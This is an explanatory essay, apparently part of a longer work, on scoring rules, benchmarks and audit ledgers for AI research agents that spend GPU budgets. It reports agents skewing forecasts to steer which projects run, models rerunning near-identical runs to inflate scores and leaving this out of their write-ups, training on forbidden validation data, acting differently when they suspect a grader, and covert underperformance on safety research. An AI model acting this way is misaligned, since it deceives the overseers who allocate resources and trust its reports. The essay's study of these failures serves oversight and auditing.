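Understating A cuts the agent's penalty by almost two thirds and reduces the laboratory's payoff by 28%. An auditor who checked the agent's forecasts against results would find it perfectly calibrated, because its forecasts for B are correct and A never runs.

A different accuracy score would not help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof. If two agents disagree only about a project that will never run, both expect the same score from any given forecast, so the same report is best for both. That report can't match two different beliefs, so at least one agent has no reason to be honest.

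Scoring the agent by how much it improves on an earlier forecast cancels the unavoidable term, but it also rewards the agent for steering the laboratory towards projects that the earlier forecast got wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. An expert agrees with the existing forecast for wind, the better investment, but knows that the forecast for solar is too optimistic. The expert claims that wind can't make a profit, so the company invests in solar and the expert collects the reward for correcting the solar forecast.

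### How random execution restores honesty

Chen and colleagues show that honest reporting is the best strategy if every project has some chance of running and the laboratory divides each project's score by its chance of running. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by choosing a question at random and giving more weight to those less likely to be chosen.

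For each project, the chance of running cancels out:

average contribution = chance of running × (penalty ÷ chance of running) = penalty

The agent's total is therefore what it would have been if every project had run:

average total = (forecast for A − 0.5)² + (forecast for B − 0.9)² + 0.25 + 0.09

An honest agent has an average penalty of 0.34, whichever project ranks first. Understating A at 0.3 raises the penalty to 0.38, and the agent no longer benefits from changing the ranking. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same weighting to agents that learn by trial and error.

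#### What it costs

Suppose a laboratory uses a total of 10,000 GPU-hours over many choices between two projects, and the two projects in each choice need the same number of GPU-hours. Each time, the lower-ranked project runs with a fixed probability, and otherwise the higher-ranked one runs.

| Chance that the lower-ranked project runs | GPU-hours it uses | Payoff lost | Standard deviation of the agent's penalty | Largest possible penalty with honest forecasts |
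|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.3% | 2.55 | 81 |
| 5% | 500 | 1.4% | 1.12 | 16.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5.6% | 0.54 | 4.1 |

At 5%, the lower-ranked project, B, uses 500 GPU-hours. Because B returns 72% as much as A, the laboratory loses the equivalent of only about 140 of those hours. If B were worthless, the laboratory would lose all 500. The runs also provide an unbiased sample for auditors.

The noise is a bigger problem than the GPU-hours. If both projects always ran, the standard deviation of the penalty would be 0.24. At 5% it is 1.12, so the laboratory needs about 22 times as many decisions to measure the average penalty as precisely. Most of the noise comes from the one case in 200 when B runs and fails, and the agent receives a penalty of 16.2 for an honest forecast. Understating A adds only 0.04 to the agent's average penalty per decision, so detecting it in training could take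 thousands of decisions.

Developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but doing so here would reward dishonest forecasts again. If the laboratory capped the penalty at 6, the agent would do better by forecasting 1.0 for B than 0.9, because the cap limits the penalty for overconfidence.

The noise also grows with the length of the queue. If 20 low-ranked proposals share the 5%, each has a 1 in 400 chance of running, and the laboratory has to multiply its score by 400 if it runs. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of high variance and large worst-case losses when the chances are small, and proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy instead. On a cluster, the proxy could be a pilot run. If every shortlisted proposal gets one, the laboratory can score every pilot forecast without weighting. This makes the agent honest about the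 pilots, but not necessarily about the full runs.

Two practical rules follow from the mathematics. The scheduler, not the agent, must make the draw and record each proposal's chance of running. Someone must also remove unsafe proposals before the draw, because the laboratory must be willing to run anything that remains.

### Giving the agent a share of the payoff

A laboratory can avoid random runs if it asks the agent for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one project, which the principal always runs. The simplest way to encourage an honest recommendation is to give the expert a fixed share of the project's payoff. With a 10% share, an agent earns 0.5 on average by recommending A and 0.36 by recommending B, so it recommends A.

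A slightly more complicated reward also reveals how much the agent expects the project to pay:

reward = stated payoff × actual payoff − (stated payoff)² ÷ 2

| Recommendation | Stated payoff | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (honest) | 12.5 |
| A | 6 | 12.0 |
| B | 3.6 (honest) | 6.5 |

This works like a sale of shares in the project. The first share is almost free and each further one costs more, so the agent buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth. If it exaggerates the project's value, it has to buy shares that cost more than it expects them to return.

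Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an arrangement of this kind can reward honesty only about the best project and its expected value. An agent earns the same whether it says that A will yield 10 half the time or 5 every time. Any extra reward for getting such details right would bias the agent towards recommending predictable projects. A laboratory that needs probabilities for every proposal, including those it rejects, therefore still needs random execution.

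Giving the agent a share of the payoff also requires measuring the payoff correctly. This is harder in practice than in an example where the payoff is given as 10, because the value of a research result may take months to appear. An agent with a share in that value also has a reason to influence the measurement. The person responsible for the later decision should set the payoff, as with the large training run.

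With several agents, the same mathematics generally rules out rewarding any of them when a project fails. This includes the rival agent recommended in the previous section. If the laboratory rewards that agent for every hypothesis it refutes, the agent gains by getting the laboratory to run projects that will fail. The laboratory could instead give it a share of the value of the final decision, which would reward it equally for finding a fatal flaw and for admitting that there isn't one.

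### Separating the forecaster from the proposer

Random execution makes an agent honest only if its score is its only incentive. Suppose the agent wrote project B and receives a small bonus whenever one of its own proposals runs. Forecasting 0.35 for A raises B's chance of running from 5% to 95% and lowers the agent's accuracy score by 0.0225 on average. The agent therefore gains from making this forecast if the bonus is above 0.025.

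*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Craig Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision and proposes compensating them for what they lose when it goes against their interests. This requires knowing what each forecaster stands to lose, so it is simpler to use a separate model as the forecaster and give it no reward for approvals.

A second forecaster can replace random execution. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two forecasters compete and scores each by the other's penalty minus its own. The laboratory uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If one forecaster understates A at 0.3 and the other reports 0.5, A still runs, and the first forecaster scores 0.25 − 0.29 = −0.04. Switching to B would lower both penalties by the same amount, so neither can gain from it.

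Hudson proves that under this rule the laboratory always gets its preferred project without having to run any bad ones. In a toy environment, training this way also removed manipulation that the models had already learned. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model may instead share a mistaken belief, and then neither would gain by correcting it.

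An accurate forecast can also mislead by leaving something out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software. The new version has a 25% chance of some failure and the old one 30%, so the new version looks safer. But the chance of a major failure is 20% for the new version and 5% for the old one, which reverses the decision.

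Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single agent report the details that matter and omit the rest. Two agents can do this if the first gives a summary and the second may add detail. If the added detail changes the decision, the second agent earns a bonus taken from the first agent's reward. The first agent then does best by giving the shortest summary that leads to a decision no further detail would change. A laboratory could apply this to experiment proposals by rewarding a second agent for naming an omitted fact, such as a loss of quality after fine-tuning, that changes whether the experiment should run.

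### The drift towards safe experiments

An agent that picks its own experiments and is rewarded for predicting their results accurately will avoid the most informative ones, because their results are the hardest to predict. If the agent is 99% sure of the result of an experiment that gives a definite yes or no, the lowest penalty it can expect is 0.01, but the expected information gain is only 0.08 bits. At even odds, the penalty rises to 0.25 and the gain to 1 bit.

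Rewarding measured gains can produce the same drift for a different reason. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained language models to propose better ideas by running their ideas and using the results as rewards. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes such training with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. An automated system implemented each idea, and the reward was the resulting accuracy or the inverse of the loss, or zero if the idea failed to run. One batch of ideas occupied 256 GPUs for one task and 1,024 for another.

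*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that the average reward rose during training, but the best reward did not. The ideas became simpler and less varied. Ideas with longer reasoning behind them were less likely to run.

To see why this happens, suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious one runs 60% of the time and reaches 0.70.

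| Idea | Average reward | Average best result of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Ambitious | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Training an agent on the average result favours simple ideas, but a laboratory should prefer ambitious ones because it keeps only the best result. One remedy is a better coding agent, so that ambitious ideas fail less often for reasons unrelated to their merit. Another is to reward the best result in a group of attempts instead of the average.

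A third remedy is to reward variety directly. Lin and colleagues, who trained a proposer on forecasts from a separate model, added a bonus for proposals of a kind that was rare within their group. They also ranked any repeat of an earlier proposal below every valid new one. Both the average and the best results improved:

| Proposer | Average gain (bits per byte) | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −0.008 | 0.011 |
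| The same model, fine-tuned only on proposals that had worked | −0.023 | 0.010 |
| GPT-6 Sol without training | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on forecasts | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Lin and colleagues did not test the variety bonus separately, so something else may have kept the best results rising. The second row suggests that training an agent to copy past successes is a poor way to teach it judgment, perhaps because successful examples don't show it when a change will fail.

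### Training models to state honest probabilities

All of these arrangements need a forecaster with calibrated probabilities, and ordinary training doesn't produce one. Most reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, because a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

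*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. With the Brier score, the formula is:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

The model's reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and says so, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence in it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

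The same formula partly protects a research agent. If the laboratory rewards the agent with the project's payoff minus the Brier penalty, the average reward is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 for A and 3.6 − 0.09 = 3.51 for B, so the agent recommends A. The agent still has an incentive to prefer predictable projects, but it can never exceed 0.25, so it would change the agent's choice only if the two projects were nearly equal in value. The laboratory can weaken this incentive further by giving accuracy less weight, though Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof implies that some of it remains at any weight above zero.

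These methods train on questions with known answers, so they can score every forecast, but a proposed experiment that never runs has no result to score a forecast against. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random execution, joint scoring and proxy outcomes as interchangeable solutions to this problem. Each makes the score depend on something the agent's report can't affect.

A laboratory can also train the forecaster on its own archive of finished experiments. The forecaster predicts each result without seeing it, and a proper scoring rule grades every forecast. Because its forecasts can't change which experiments ran, it can't improve its score by underrating the ones that are hard to predict. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that when the results are known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning and avoids its sampling noise.

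An archive contains only experiments that somebody once thought worth running, so it provides little evidence about the proposals that people always reject. The laboratory can fill some of that gap on small models, where it has enough compute to run every proposal in a batch, whatever its rank. Random execution on the main cluster is then needed only to keep the agent's forecasts honest at scales where the laboratory can't test every proposal. This takes far fewer runs than training the agent to forecast honestly from the start.

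## Testing an agent before it gets a budget, and auditing it afterwards

Training can make honest and useful proposals more likely, but a laboratory still has to find out whether a particular agent makes them. Before giving the agent a budget, the laboratory can test it on research problems and compare its results with those of human experts. This test takes days and covers only a few problems. Afterwards, the laboratory can audit the agent by recording everything it proposes and comparing its forecasts with the results. The audit covers the agent's real work, but it takes about a hundred finished experiments to reveal a moderate bias.

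### TasteVal

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Most benchmarks for research agents mix it with coding ability, because the same agent designs the experiments and writes the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates the two. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the numbers. The model then decides what to try next. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. Another sends back any report in which the coding agent offers advice.

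Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks from scratch and keep them secret so models can't learn the solutions in advance. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. The model gets its score on one set of data during the run, but its final score comes from another set it never sees.

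Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

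If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran most models six times on every task. The table shows some of the 20 models they tested. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the score of the expert's final result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
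| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between them by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the tasks. Because results vary so much between tasks, a laboratory that mostly tunes training data should care more about a model's result on data-tuning tasks than about its average.

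Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores in less than half the GPU time, but its final results were only 14% better. The multiplier also assumes one experiment at a time on one GPU, so it doesn't show how well an agent would use a hundred GPUs at once.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and doubled every 14 months before that. Final results have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Because the multiplier now grows so quickly, a laboratory that tested its agent in spring has little idea by autumn how the latest model would do.

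### Weaknesses behind the high score

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule. The models knew they would be scored but not how, and they received no scores during the run. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the scoring rule, so the comparison also understates how well the models would do against experts who couldn't.

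Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. Most research on a large model resembles this version of the task, because the laboratory can't directly measure what it wants from the next model.

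The models also won without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 final submissions. Some followed an existing recipe and others combined or changed published methods, but none contained a new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Of the human experts' final submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% changed one, so they contained no inventions either. The tasks therefore reward good use of what is already known, and the results don't show whether either group would have invented something if it had needed to.

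Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the noise floor in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement below it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The best experts proposed 49 experiments per task and cancelled five, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one.

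These habits did little harm on TasteVal, which is designed to have low-noise scoring. They would do more harm in reinforcement learning, where rewards fluctuate and a lucky run is easy to mistake for progress.

More thinking between experiments may help. In one version, Opus 5 could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or its experiment had finished. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. This version was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary one, at 53% more total cost, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

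### Three tests with worse results

Anthropic's benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a model's judgment without running any experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

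The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely above chance, and no other model was clearly above chance. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that other experts would agree with the researchers 77% of the time. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting.

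Some of the errors have simple causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. A laboratory that uses a model to compare proposals should show it each pair in both orders, without the original question.

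The expert labels are noisy too. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to the remaining pairs, which differed most clearly in quality, so experts would agree less often on an ordinary queue.

An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), used citations instead of opinions. Models read summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and predicted which paper in a pair would gather citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted poorly. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of research value, and they had no human results for comparison.

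In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to produce a complete invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method for the later stages of training. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

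Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's gave 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch AI allowed for the extra time and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, 15% remained, and Sol seems to have got that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 still fell short of SDPO's result when given the paper's text, as did newer models whose training data probably included the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as is thinking of one.

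| Test | What the model has to do | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Raise a score by designing a series of experiments | Best expert attempt | 2.3 times as efficient |
| TASTE | Pick the better of two safety proposals | An experienced researcher's preference | 60% agreement (experts 77%) |
| TastyBench | Rank papers by future citations | Actual citations | Poor for every model |
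| InnovationEval | Invent and build a training method | One published method | 15% of its gain |

#### Why the results differ

Differences between the models explain only part of this, because GPT-5.6 Sol took both evaluations and achieved 92% of the experts' gain on TasteVal but 15% of SDPO's gain on InnovationEval. Known methods were enough to do well on TasteVal, where a separate agent also wrote the code. On InnovationEval, Sol had to write its own code and match a method that was new when it was published. SDPO is also a proven success from a field where many human projects fail, so it sets a higher standard than a typical human attempt would. It is also only one task, and a different innovation might have given a different score.

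Opus 5 performed about as well as the best experts on TasteVal but no better than guessing on TASTE, and feedback explains much of the gap. A model can make several poor choices on TasteVal, see the scores and recover, whereas on TASTE it has one chance to judge a proposal and learns nothing from the answer. TasteVal also uses measured scores, which settle whether an experiment worked, while TASTE relies on expert preferences, which may be mistaken.

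These results support giving a strong model a budget for small experiments on a question someone else has chosen, when measurements are frequent and reliable. They give much less support for letting the model choose the question, or for approving a single large experiment because the model thinks it is the best.

### Designing an entry test

A laboratory can build its own version of TasteVal from projects it has recently finished. The projects should be newer than the model's training data, because recalling an answer doesn't demonstrate judgment. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on InnovationEval by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it never mentioned in its write-up. Some of the tasks should hide the scoring rule.

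At least one task should have no solution. Suppose the agent can adjust a setting that makes no difference, and the score varies between seeds. If the agent makes ten runs and reports the best, it will claim an average gain of 1.54 standard deviations. An agent that measures that variation first should report no gain. This test takes little compute, and it checks for the weakness that Jaffe and Sherburn saw in Fable 5.1.

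Running eight tasks six times each takes up to 1,920 GPU-hours. The 48 runs would cost about $13,500 at Opus 5.5's average of $282 per run, which includes model calls. That is too expensive a test for an agent that will receive 1,000 GPU-hours, but a laboratory can test each new model once and share the result among all its teams. Testing human experts the same way would cost far more, since their attempts averaged $9,123 each.

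The 48 runs would be more informative if they covered more tasks. With 24 tasks and two runs on each, Opus 5.5's interval would narrow from 1.15–4.37 to about 1.6–3.4, assuming all of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours writing each task, so the 16 extra tasks would take about 480 hours.

The laboratory should also test the agent in the same setup it will use on the cluster, because a different setup can change how the agent works even when its score barely changes. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did its own coding and 0.84 when it gave instructions to a separate coding agent. That difference is well within the noise. But when it did its own coding, it made about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

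### The ledger

Once the agent has a budget, the laboratory needs a permanent ledger of every proposal, with its forecast, cluster time used and result. The scheduler should write it automatically from the experiment cards and the cluster's own logs, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The ledger should include rejected proposals and crashed runs. Without them, an agent that submits fifty proposals and finishes the five best looks the same as one that submits five.

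Here is an example with invented figures. The agent makes a forecast for every proposal in the queue, including another team's. Gains are in standard deviations of past results.

| No. | Whose idea | Decision | GPU-hours: requested → used | Forecast gain | Measured gain | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's | Approved | 40 → 52 | 1.2 | 0.7 | – |
| 2 | Agent's | Approved | 60 → 66 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
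| 3 | Other team's | Approved | 50 → 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| 4 | Other team's | Drawn by lottery (5% chance) | 30 → 33 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| 5 | Agent's | Approved | 80 → 104 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |
| 6 | Other team's | Approved | 40 → 45 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Agent's | Approved | 50 → 20 | 0.9 | Crashed | – |
| 8 | Other team's | Rejected | 35 → 0 | 0.2 | – | – |

The forecasts for the six finished experiments were correct on average, but the agent's own ideas fell 0.3 short of their forecasts, while the other team's exceeded theirs by 0.3. If this continued, the agent would get GPU-hours that the other team would have used better. The agent's finished experiments also used 23% more GPU-hours than requested, compared with 7% more for the other team's.

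The rerun of experiment 2 needs an explanation. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two honestly reported runs would have a standard deviation of 0.28, and a gap of at least 0.7 would occur about once in 75 reruns. The auditor should check the scheduler's log for other runs of the same experiment that the agent didn't report.

Experiment 4 ran only because the lottery picked it, and it did almost as well as the experiments the agent ranked highest. Running some proposals at random keeps forecasts truthful and gives the auditor the only direct evidence about proposals the agent ranked low. If 3 of 20 such runs turn out to have deserved approval, the best estimate is that 15% of the low-ranked proposals deserved it, with a 95% interval from 3% to 38%. Twenty runs can therefore show that the ranking misses some good ideas, but they give only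 a rough estimate of how many.

### How many runs an audit needs

Six experiments are far too few to prove favouritism. The number needed depends on the residual spread, the typical size of the errors that remain even when forecasts are unbiased. For a forecaster as good as Opus 5.5 in Bansal and colleagues' study, which explained 49% of the variation in results, the spread is √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71 standard deviations. The formula is:

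runs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × residual spread ÷ bias)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size. To detect a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, the audit needs (2.8 × 0.71 ÷ 0.2)², or about 100 runs. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many runs.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Sample needed |
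|---|---|
| Forecasts too high by 0.2 on average | About 100 finished runs |
| Forecasts too high by 0.1 on average | About 400 finished runs |
| Own ideas overrated by 0.2 relative to others' | About 200 finished runs of each kind |
| Only 80% of the predicted differences appear | About 130 finished runs |
| Agent reports the best of three seeds as a single run | About 20 reruns |

Comparing the agent's own ideas with others' takes four times as many runs in total as measuring the average bias, because the auditor has to estimate two averages, each from only half of the runs. Detecting a gap as large as the 0.6 in the specimen would take about 22 finished runs of each kind.

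The fourth row comes from a regression of results on forecasts, which fits the line:

measured gain = a + b × forecast gain

If the forecasts are accurate, a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. A negative a with b near 1 means the agent overstates every gain by the same amount. If b is 0.8, as it was for Opus 5.5 in Bansal and colleagues' study, the laboratory should shrink predicted differences by a fifth. If b is near 0, the forecasts contain no useful information.

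The regression works even if the laboratory ran only the proposals with the highest forecasts, as long as it chose them by those forecasts alone. But a narrow range of forecasts makes the slope hard to measure. If the laboratory ran only the top 15%, it would need about 670 runs instead of 130. Adding some low-ranked proposals from the lottery widens the range and reduces the number of runs needed.

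Large experiments rarely provide such samples. The runs in Hugging Face's data project used about 304 GPU-hours each, so 100 of them would have needed nearly three times the agent's whole budget. An agent that finishes ten runs a week would also need ten weeks to reach 100 and about nine months to reach 400, and the laboratory may have replaced the model by then. Combining the records of all agents that use the same model is faster, since 20 such agents would finish 400 runs in two weeks. If many of those runs belong to one project, they may share the same mistake, so the auditor should treat them as fewer than 400 independent results.

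An auditor who makes five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will raise at least one alarm about an honest agent 23% of the time. One statistical flag is a reason to examine the agent's logs and collect more runs, but not enough to take away its budget.

### Reruns and forbidden shortcuts

Someone other than the agent should repeat a sample of its finished experiments with new seeds. The sample must be random, because if the auditor repeats only the best results, most will score lower the second time even if the agent is honest. This is the optimizer's curse: results picked for being the best usually owe part of their score to luck.

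Agents can also misuse reruns. On InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress and repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. The transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. An auditor would have learned little about the reruns from the write-ups, but would have seen the pattern at once by counting near-identical runs in the scheduler's log.

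Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditing agent based on Opus 5.5 to check TasteVal for forbidden shortcuts. A fresh copy of the agent examined each finished run, with access to the task, the transcripts and the logs. People then checked every submission it flagged and discarded those with confirmed violations. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbids. It accounted for 33% of invalid submissions.

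The auditing agent found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. The rate was as high as 10% for some older models. The zero counts are reassuring but don't prove that the newer models never commit violations. Opus 5.5, for example, completed about 42 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. Checking what the auditing agent flags removes false alarms but doesn't show what it missed. A laboratory can measure that by planting known violations in old runs and counting how many the agent finds.

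### Cutting or widening the budget

A new agent's first budget should allow enough runs for a useful audit. With 2,000 GPU-hours and a limit of 20 per experiment, the agent can finish 100 runs, which is enough to detect an average bias of 0.2. After the audit, the laboratory can decide how the agent should continue.

| What the ledger shows | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too high by a steady proportion | Optimism or exaggeration | Keep the budget and scale the forecasts down |
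| Own ideas fall short, others' ideas exceed forecasts | Self-preference | Let a different model rank the proposals |
| Forecasts nearly always right, gains close to zero | The agent picks safe experiments | Reward the best result, or reserve hours for bolder ideas |
| Reruns fall well below the first results | Unreported seeds or careless measurement | Require repeat runs and read the full logs |
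| A confirmed hidden run or altered score | Broken rules, whatever the motive | Require approval for every run |

The first two problems don't require cutting the agent's budget, because the laboratory can correct for them and still benefit from the agent's work. A hidden run is more serious because it makes the rest of the ledger unreliable.

If the records are sound, the size of the budget should depend on the value of the agent's results. Suppose a GPU-hour costs 3 credits and the agent's first 2,000 GPU-hours returned 9,000 credits of value, or 4.5 per hour, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 5.6. The whole interval is above the price, so the laboratory has a good reason to increase the budget. If the interval ran from 2.0 to 7.0, the laboratory should keep the budget the same and collect more results. If it ran from 1.0 to 2.5, the laboratory should cut the budget.

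The average can still mislead, because a larger budget would go to the agent's next-best ideas. The auditor should look at the experiments that barely won approval. If those returned 2 credits per GPU-hour, the agent already has more time than it can use well, even with an average of 4.5. If they returned 4, and the ledger contains similar proposals that the agent lacked the budget to run, doubling the budget is reasonable. Raising the size limit for each experiment should be a separate decision, since a record of 20-hour runs is weak evidence of how well the agent would choose a 2,000-hour one.

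### What an audit misses

A ledger contains only proposed experiments, so if an agent never proposes testing its favourite assumption, an auditor will find no entry for that test. The laboratory can look for such gaps by occasionally giving the same question and records to a different model or a person and comparing the two lists of proposals.

The ledger can also mislead if its measurements are flawed. If a benchmark rewards long answers, an agent can accurately predict higher scores, reproduce them in every rerun and pass every statistical check while making the model worse. Only a later result, such as whether the change helped in the large training run, can expose this, and by then the agent may have made hundreds of similar choices.

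Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 16 Fable 5.1 runs for signs of this. In about half of them, the model discussed a "grader" or "verifier", and it often chose the stricter reading of a rule in case the grader disqualified its work. A model that is careful because it expects a grader may be less careful during normal work. The auditor should therefore sample normal work after the runs have finished, without giving any sign beforehand of which runs it will examine.

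Deliberate underperformance is the hardest problem to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that one of OpenAI's leading models did worse on safety research without disclosing it. Suppose an agent forecasts a small gain for a safety experiment, does the work badly and gets a small gain. The forecast is accurate, a rerun gives the same result and the experiment stays within budget. To detect this, the laboratory has to give some of the same experiment cards to a different model and compare the results by subject. If the agent matches the other model on optimisers but does worse on safety, the auditor should examine how it did the safety work, even though its forecasts were all accurate.
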